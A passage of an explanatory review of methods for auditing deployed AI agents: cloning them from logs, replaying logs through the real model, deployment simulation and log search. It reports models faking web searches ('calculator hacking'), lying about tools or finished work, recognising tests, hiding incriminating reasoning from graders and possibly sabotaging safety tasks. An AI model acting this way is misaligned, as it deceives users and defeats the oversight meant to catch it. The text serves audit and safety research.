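The researchers then let the clones drive for 100 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, counting collisions and traffic standstills as failures. Except for the most heavily simplified trees, clones of the first program averaged one or two failures, and clones of the second averaged three or four. With an error rate of 2.5%, a vehicle would choose differently from the original about 25 times in 1,000 steps, so nearly all of these mistakes must have been harmless. An auditor can't assume the same of a software agent's mistakes, because a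 single wrong command can permanently delete a file.

The clones failed badly when the candidate features were replaced with the positions and movements of nearby vehicles, which left out the junctions. They also failed badly when trained only on the smallest track, which offered too little variety. Training only on the largest track worked well, so the variety of situations in the logs was what mattered.

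Some medium-sized trees failed less often than the largest ones, perhaps because they changed acceleration less often. If an auditor used these clones to estimate how often the original crashes, the estimate would therefore depend partly on the size of the tree.

Bewley and colleagues left for later work the task of using the trees to explain the originals. Their results show that a readable clone can drive acceptably, but not that it follows the same rules as the original. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a decision tree as a basis for explaining an agent, but it trains the tree with DAgger, which an auditor who has only logs can't use.

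### How often a clone's weaknesses appear in the original

Security researchers have measured how often a clone's weaknesses are also present in the original. An agent has a weakness if a tiny change in what it observes makes it choose a different action.

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, cloned three agents trained with different algorithms to balance a pole on a moving cart. They made three clones of each agent, using 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 observed steps. They then counted how many times per 500-step episode a change that altered the clone's action also altered the original's:

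| Original's training algorithm | Clone from 1,000 steps | Clone from 2,500 steps | Clone from 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 3.3 | 78.2 | 175.1 |
| A2C | 21.6 | 151.5 | 156.4 |
| PPO2 | 74.7 | 113.0 | 173.9 |

The weaknesses transferred at 0.7% to 35% of all steps. Behzadan and Hsu don't report how many steps revealed a weakness in the clone, so the share of the clone's weaknesses that transferred may be higher. They also don't report how often random changes of the same size would have altered the original's action, so some of the transfers might have happened with random changes too.

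Two conditions favoured the clones. The task has only two actions, left and right, so when the original and the clone both change their action, they often change to the same one. The clones also learned from the original's rewards and practised in a copy of the environment, which an auditor may not be able to arrange.

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) ran a similar test on two Atari games, two simulated bodies and a driving simulator. Some clones had the same network design as the original and others had a different one. For the game and driving agents, the clones learned from the values that the original assigned to every available action, which deployment logs rarely contain. The researchers measured how the original's performance changed, not what share of the clone's weaknesses transferred.

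### Why a finding needs a check on the original

A clone's failure doesn't prove that the original would fail. It may come from the clone's training or from drift, as with the Mario clone that got stuck at obstacles the original always cleared. An auditor can put the original in the same state, and if it fails too, the failure is confirmed. If the original acts at random, the auditor may have to repeat the test many times.

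The absence of failures is harder to check. Let V be the set of weaknesses that the auditor finds in the clone, and W the set that the original really has. Testing every member of V on the original gives

|V ∩ W| / |V|

which is the share of the findings that are real. To conclude that the original is safe, the auditor would need a different ratio,

|V ∩ W| / |W|

which is the share of the original's weaknesses that the clone revealed. The auditor can't calculate this, because W is unknown.

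Behzadan and Hsu's results for the DQN agent show that a poor clone can mislead an auditor. An auditor with only the clone trained on 1,000 steps would have confirmed about three weaknesses per episode and might have called the agent robust. The clone trained on 5,000 steps exposed about 175 in the same agent.

An auditor can estimate the second ratio for faults that already appear in the logs. If the held-out logs contain 20 forbidden deletions, the auditor can put the clone in the state just before each one, run it repeatedly, and see whether it ever deletes the file. If it does so in 12 of the 20 cases, the clone reveals about 60% of such deletions, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. This estimate doesn't cover kinds of misconduct that are absent from the logs.

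### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers often study an open language model and hope that their findings also apply to a closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. None of the models had been cloned from another for the study.

Most of the analysis used yes-or-no questions about a short passage. For each question x, the researchers calculated the model's log-odds,

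ℓ(x) = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much ℓ changed. A large change means the answer depended on that sentence. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the squared correlation between the two models' values. r² is 1 if a straight line relates the two sets of values perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation.

| What the researchers compared | Median r² across all pairs |
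|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answers | 0.718 |
| Effect of removing a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effect of removing a word | 0.168 |

The median between open and closed models was 0.669 for the answers and 0.404 for the effect of removing a sentence. Random measurement error explains little of the disagreement about that effect, since repeating the measurement gave an r² of at least 0.913.

Part of the agreement on answers comes from both models tending to say yes when yes is correct. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the median for the answers fell to 0.498, slightly above the 0.428 for the effect of removing a sentence. On questions that both models answered correctly, the models agreed more about the effect of removing a sentence than about their confidence in the answer. So the gap between the first two rows of the table is partly due to how the researchers pooled the questions.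 Still, an r² of around 0.45 is too low for an auditor to assume that two models have the same reasons for their answers.

Results also varied widely between questions, which averages don't show. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to identify the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen's top sentence matched GPT-4o's 82% of the time. A simple rule that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question, which needs much less computation, got 63%. On the remaining questions, Qwen's rate was 47%. Selecting questions on which Qwen was confident didn't help.

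A clone may likewise copy the original's deletions but respond to a different cue, as in the example of the storage alerts and maintenance notices. Training on the original's actions might bring a clone's reasons closer to the original's, but Chlenski and colleagues did not test this.

Their results also weaken the case for building a clone to look inside it. The open models' attention patterns, which show how strongly a model links each part of a text to the others, were very similar, with a median r² of 0.904. But these patterns barely predicted which sentences affected another model's answer (0.002). *Would this change your answer?* gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from another model and asked whether a certain edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. Giving Opus any of three tools for reading the other model's internal activity did not improve its predictions, so even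 looking inside the original may not help.

Chlenski and colleagues' method requires the original's probabilities for the possible answers and the ability to run the original on edited prompts. They left out the Claude and GPT-5 models because these don't provide any probabilities. An auditor with only logs couldn't use the method.

### Scoring the actions the original really took

*Proxy Confidence* uses a second model to evaluate what the original did. The second model never chooses an action, so it can't cause drift or take the episode into unfamiliar situations that the original never reached.

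The researchers turned the second model's probabilities into a confidence score in several ways. One asks the model whether the action is correct and uses the probability of "yes". Another measures how much the user's request raises the probability of the details in the action:

ln P(action | full context) − ln P(action | context without the request)

The score is high if the file-deleting agent deletes a directory that the user named, because the request makes that name much more probable. The score is close to zero if the agent picks a directory with a common name that the user never mentioned.

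They checked the scores against test results or known correct answers, and measured the probability that a correct action gets a higher score than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. On a set of interactive coding tasks, the yes-or-no question reached 0.894, compared with 0.788 for the original agent's stated confidence. On 139 solutions to difficult programming problems, the figures were 0.825 and 0.598. Pooled over five sets of tasks, including the interactive coding tasks, the advantage was much smaller, at 0.022.

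An auditor could use such scores to decide which logged actions to read. In one test, the researchers planted an error in one tool call per episode and allowed one review per episode. Reviewing the call with the lowest confidence fixed the error in 92% of episodes on one dataset and 65% on another. Reviewing a random call fixed it in 42% and 40%.

The method did poorly when the user had left out information that the tool required. The yes-or-no question then scored 0.517, barely better than chance. In some tasks, the wrong action was the more ordinary one, so the second model gave it a higher probability than the right one. The auditor would then have to reverse the score, and would need some actions already labelled as right or wrong to know when to do so.

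A correct action may also be forbidden. If a user asks for more disk space, deleting the backups would provide it but may break the company's rules. An auditor could instead ask the second model whether an action follows the rules, though *Proxy Confidence* did not test that.

A clone could score logged actions in the same way, but it would probably pick out different ones. If the agent deletes backups every week, its clone will have learned to give those deletions a high probability. An independent model is therefore better for finding habitual misconduct, while the clone would be more useful for finding actions that are out of character, such as a single deletion by an agent that normally asks first.

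### Predicting one model with another

When an auditor asks about a new situation, the logs contain no action to score the clone's prediction against. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested how well one language model can learn to predict another. The researchers asked models about properties of an answer without letting them write the answer out. For example, they asked for the second character of the reply the model would give if told to continue a list of animals. They trained the models on such questions from six datasets and tested them on six others.

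Binder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, after training on facts about its own behaviour, predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same kind of facts about Llama, was correct 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. They concluded that each model has some access to its own tendencies that an outside observer lacks.

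This isn't quite a test of cloning, because GPT-4o had to predict a property of an answer without writing it. An auditor could let a clone write the answer and then look at the second character. The low accuracy may partly reflect the difficulty of predicting the property in one step.

Binder and colleagues also tested whether models could predict if Llama would change its answer when a user replied "Are you sure?", a question closer to an audit. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, did just as well as Llama itself. GPT-4o was correct 76.5% of the time and Llama 74.5%, where chance was 50%.

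The models did no better than guessing the most common answer on some questions about longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. This is a reason to doubt that we can learn about a 50-step episode by asking a model to predict it.

In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by further training, but didn't train it on any questions about the change. Its predictions about itself then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A clone trained on logs from an older version of an agent has no way to adjust its predictions like this when the agent changes.

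Later studies disagree about whether a model predicts itself better than another model can. *Would this change your answer?* used a broader set of questions, based on edits to real prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on nearly 24,000 claims about how such edits affect one of the two models, then repeated the training with claims about the other. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself.

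*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself, and reports that the predictor's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself. But *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found an advantage on three kinds of question about models' internal workings, even over more capable models. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the advantage may be fragile, or that it may need more training data to appear on broader questions.

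Similarity between the models may explain part of the disagreement. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another because the two models differ, for example in their training data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, and had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what similarity explained. This gives auditors another reason to build the clone from a base model as close to the original's as possible.

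A strong general model may make the training unnecessary. In *Would this change your answer?*, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted models' behaviour from only a transcript and the proposed edit, without training on that behaviour. On held-out cases, the trained models scored within 0.03 of Opus, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Before relying on a clone, an auditor could have a strong model read the same logged histories and predict the original's next actions. If the clone's predictions are no better, there is little reason to think it has learned anything specific to the original.

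### The audit questions each study can answer

None of these studies cloned a deployed language-model agent from its logs, put the clone in a new situation, and then checked the result on the original. Each covers only part of that process:

| Study | What stood in for the original | Check against the original | Audit question it can help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Additive models trained on recorded risk scores | Known formula for one system, police statement for another, none for COMPAS | Which recorded inputs its familiar decisions depend on |
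| Bewley and colleagues | Decision trees trained on logged driving | Held-out actions, but not the reasons for them | How it acts in familiar traffic |
| Behzadan and Hsu | Clones trained on 1,000 to 5,000 observed steps, plus practice | Every weakness tried on the original | Its worst behaviour, but only for confirmed weaknesses |
| Xiao and colleagues | Clones trained on the original's outputs | Original's performance under attack | Its worst behaviour, but only for confirmed weaknesses |
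| Chlenski and colleagues | Other language models, not cloned from the original | Original run on edited prompts | Which parts of a prompt an answer depends on |
| *Proxy Confidence* | Open model that scores the original's own actions | Test results and known correct answers | What it did, and which actions to review |
| Binder and colleagues | Another language model trained on the original's answers | Original's real answers | How it would respond to a new prompt, for some short answers |
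| *Would this change your answer?* | Another language model trained on the effects of edits | Original run on edited prompts | How it would respond to a changed prompt |

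## Deployed systems: replaying logs through the real model

An auditor who can still run the real model can give it the first part of a logged episode and see what it does next, so they don't need a clone. OpenAI uses this method, which it calls deployment simulation, to predict how a new model will behave before releasing it. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, Marcus Williams and colleagues at the company checked the predictions against what happened after release.

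### How deployment simulation works

The logs come from a model already in use, and the model under test is usually its successor. To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, for example, the researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2:

1. Pick user messages at random from the old model's conversations. Keep each message and everything before it (the prefix), and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
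3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade each response for known kinds. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It excluded business accounts and the coding agent Codex. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about what a tool returned. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalized their forecasts after the model's release but before anyone on the team saw the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

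### How accurate the forecasts were

In 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, was right in 7 of the 13 (54%). Three of its six misses were for extremist content, where the test found no failures in either model and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the forecasts were right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

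Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. The rates published for GPT-5.4 alone give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives about 0.87. (Both figures are calculations from the published rates, not results the researchers report.)

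The simulation did not beat this simple baseline, which assumes that the new model misbehaves as often as the old one, although the researchers had predicted that it would. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a test of whether it was better gave p = 0.66. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, however, because it includes only categories where assuming no change is bound to be wrong, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

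The worst prediction error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of simulated responses would have caught it before release. In GPT-5.2, the rate was 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses. The simulation predicted that it would fall to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2.

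### Prefix error and environment error

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate these causes, the researchers went back after GPT-5.4's release and replayed its own conversations through it. This gives three rates for each kind of misbehaviour:

- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 continuing GPT-5.2's conversations
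- S, from GPT-5.4 continuing its own conversations in the simulation
- R, the real rate in use

The overall error is then a product:

F / R = (F / S) × (S / R)

F/S is the prefix error, since only the conversations differ. S/R is the environment error, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same but the surroundings differ. The two errors can partly cancel if they are in opposite directions.

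The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the main cause was running the model on different software from that used in production, which they have since fixed.

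This split is useful to an auditor because the model that produced the logs is also the one under audit. If the logs are a fair sample of current use, there is little prefix error, and the auditor can measure the environment error directly by replaying ordinary prefixes through the file-deleting agent and comparing how often it deletes files with how often it did in the logs. A large difference means there is a fault in the test setup. With a clone, the same difference could come from the setup or the clone.

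Replaying unedited prefixes adds little to counting deletions in the logs unless the auditor replays each state many times. A log records only one action in each state, but with a thousand replays an auditor can measure a 2% chance of deletion. The auditor can also edit the history, for example by changing an earlier command's output so that the disk appears full. The accuracy figures above don't cover edited histories, which may contain details that would never occur together in real use.

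Old logs also make the replay less reliable. In the median category, rates of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt, which OpenAI can update during a deployment, may explain some of this variation. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations.

### Long episodes and simulated tools

Regenerating one response largely avoids compounding errors, because the model reads a fixed logged history that its reply can't change. In the researchers' preliminary tests, simulating several turns of conversation brought no meaningful improvement.

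A coding agent, though, may make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user. Once it issues a command that isn't in the log, nobody has a record of what the computer would have returned, and running the command on live systems to find out would be risky.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model make up the tool's output. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, and gave the second model several aids:

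- the original episode, so that a repeated command can get the same result, including any network failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands
- a database of earlier commands and their outputs
- read-only access to network services

They then showed a judge, built on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated continuation of the same episode. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all the aids, the rate rose to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the judge could not tell them apart.

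The agent's conduct is a better test than a judge, who may overlook a difference that affects whether the agent misbehaves. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks through GPT-5.4 with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real episodes. OpenAI says the differences were only just within the margins of error. If an agent seldom deletes files, a margin that size could be several times its deletion rate.

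Errors can compound even with the real model because the environment is simulated. Suppose one simulated output in 200 is wrong in a way that changes the agent's next command. If these mistakes are independent, about 63% of episodes with 200 tool calls will contain at least one. After the first mistake, the agent is in a situation it would not have reached in real use. It still responds as the original agent would in that situation, which a clone might not. But the original episode is less useful for simulating later outputs once the agent's actions differ from those in the log, and an auditor who tests a full disk causes that difference deliberately.

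### Whether the model notices the test

Replay also reduces the problem of agents behaving better when they recognise a test. To measure this in GPT-5.2, the researchers asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was real or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about having its alignment tested and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how others oversee it.

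| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Staged tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The ranges cover six groups of staged tests, some of which measure ability rather than safety. The separate copy's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

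On all three measures, replayed conversations looked slightly less like tests than real ones did. A participant in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* suggested that tool errors and other surprises make models suspect a test, and that fewer of these happen in a replay without simulated tools. If so, a clumsy edit to a history could make a model more suspicious. For example, an agent deleting files might well suspect a test if it finds the disk full moments after the log showed plenty of free space.

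Two of the three measures depend on the model writing down its suspicions, and many of the misbehaviour graders also read its reasoning. Written reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for an audit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the graders missed, although OpenAI also found Astra better behaved in other tests.

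Replaying logs through the real model doesn't help if the model deliberately hides what it would do. After Astra's launch, the publication Transformer quoted Williams, the simulation study's first author, as "very worried" that the model was sabotaging safety-related tasks it disliked. The same article quoted OpenAI's view that it would probably fail to catch covert underperformance.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have replicated the forecasting study since it was published in June 2026. An outside group could run the same kind of replay on its own conversations, but only OpenAI has the real rates to compare the results with.

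### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors can often run the model, as any paying customer can, but have no logs of how people use it. This is the reverse of the problem that a clone solves. One substitute for logs is *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of a million conversations between ChatGPT and users who agreed to share them in return for free access.

The OpenAI researchers had three GPT-5-series models each write new final responses to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The predicted rates of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent conversations. Predictions from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. This is a modest result, but the conversations were two to three years old and their original replies came from GPT-3.5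 and GPT-4.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Replaying WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at about the rate seen in real use, though the old conversations contained none. Because outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning, Sheahan and Carroll also repeated the grading without it. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but predictions of how often models concealed their uncertainty became about three times worse.

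The six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or about having finished work, had errors about 37 times as large as the other kinds. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An auditor of the file-deleting agent would find hardly anything in WildChat that resembles the agent's work, and nobody has checked a similar public collection of agent logs against real rates.

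Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned responses. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging high-stakes tests, and they ranked in almost the same order on both (a rank correlation of 0.973). Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. The WildChat results may reflect something that also matters in dangerous situations, or Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on ordinary faults such as making things up.

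### Running the real driving software

Replaying random samples is a poor way to study rare events. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Engineers who test self-driving cars faced this problem earlier, and one solution was to run the real software in a simulator and steer the simulation towards dangerous situations.

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) ran openpilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, on a simulated highway with five other vehicles. They varied the weather and traffic, and each run lasted up to ten seconds. They counted a run as a failure if the car came within a tenth of a second of a collision. This happened in about one run in 10,000, or once every 1,250 miles.

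To measure such a rate to within about 10% by random sampling would take roughly a million runs. The researchers instead used a method called multilevel splitting. It starts with random runs, discards the safest, and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the more dangerous ones. Repeating this moves the whole set towards a crash. If L₁, L₂ and so on are ever shorter times to collision, the failure rate is

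P(below L₁) × P(below L₂, given below L₁) × …

Each factor is large enough to estimate from a few hundred runs. For example, if four stages each keep one run in ten, the factors multiply to one in 10,000. A model trained on the dangerous runs then generated more of them, and this needed about a hundredth as many simulations as random sampling for the same precision.

They also found a failure that a clone might well have missed. When low sun blinded the camera, openpilot's vision software correctly output a high uncertainty for the position of the car in front. The planning software used this uncertainty poorly and accelerated into the car. The fault appeared only when both parts ran together, and a clone trained on ordinary drives would have had few or no examples of it.

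To run the real system, the researchers had to adapt openpilot to different hardware, write a fake camera driver, and synchronise openpilot's clock with the simulator's. The simulator had no radar, which most real cars with openpilot use, so some of the crashes might not happen on the road. Models trained to imitate human drivers controlled the other vehicles. If those imitations are unrealistic, the estimated failure rate is biased even when the real software runs faithfully.

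The method also needs a measure of how close each run came to disaster. Time to collision works well for a car. An auditor of the file-deleting agent would have to invent an equivalent, perhaps a score that rises when the agent lists old files, rises again when it writes a deletion command, and peaks when it runs one. A poor score would steer the search away from any deletion that came without warning. For future replays, Williams and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of oversampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble and then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling.

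### Searching the logs themselves

An auditor can find misconduct that has already happened by reading the logs, without a clone or a replay. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* warns that an agent's scores can conceal dangerous actions, so the logs are worth reading even when the agent finishes its tasks.

Software can do much of the log reading. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompts and system instructions and checks its logged episodes against them. If the file-deleting agent's instructions require it to ask before removing anything, such a tool could flag every deletion it made without asking first. The tool would not have that rule to check if the log omitted the system prompt or the company never wrote the rule down.

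Searching one episode at a time also misses misconduct spread over several. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, note that people who misuse agents for hacking often split a harmful task among many accounts, so that each transcript looks harmless. A clone trained on those transcripts would learn the separate pieces, and running it would not reveal the plan that connected them.

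### How the methods compare with a clone

| Method | What the auditor needs | Main cost | New situations | Rare misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the logs | Logs | Grading every episode | No | Only if it happened and the search catches it |
| Replaying logs through the original | Logs and a way to run the original | Model calls, plus simulated tools for agents | Yes, by editing histories, with unknown accuracy | Poor with random samples, better from chosen risky states |
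| Replaying public conversations | A way to run the original | Model calls | Only those in the public data | Poor, especially for agents |
| Running the whole system in a simulator | The complete system and a realistic simulator | Building and checking the simulator | Yes, if the simulator can represent them | Good, if the auditor can measure near misses |
| Running a clone | Logs, and an environment or simulated tools | Training, then usually cheap runs | Yes, but the base model may supply the answer | Cheap to search for, but findings need a check on the original |

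A clone has few advantages when the auditor can run the original. The clone's commands also need responses from simulated tools, so a long rollout contains errors from both the clone and the tools. If the clone costs less to run, the auditor could still use it to search for histories that end in a deletion and replay only those through the original, as Xu and colleagues did when they used their surrogate to choose tests for the real agent.

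An auditor may not need a clone even if the company won't let outsiders run its agent. The company might agree to replay a list of histories supplied by the auditor and return the agent's responses. The auditor would have to trust the company to use the right model and return every response, but could include some unedited histories as a check and compare the results with the logs.

A clone is hard to avoid when nobody can run the original and the question is about a situation the logs don't contain. Suppose the file-deleting agent destroys a customer's records, the company shuts it down, and the provider withdraws the underlying model. The logs show what the agent did, but not whether it would have stopped if the user had been available to answer a question. Investigators can no longer replay the episode with that change to find out. They could train a clone, or ask a strong general model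 to predict the agent's action from its logs, but they couldn't confirm either answer.

If the provider announces the model's withdrawal in advance, the auditor can replay the most important histories, with and without edits, while the model is still running, and save the responses. These responses would answer some later questions directly, and auditors could use them to test any future clone on situations that the deployment logs don't contain.
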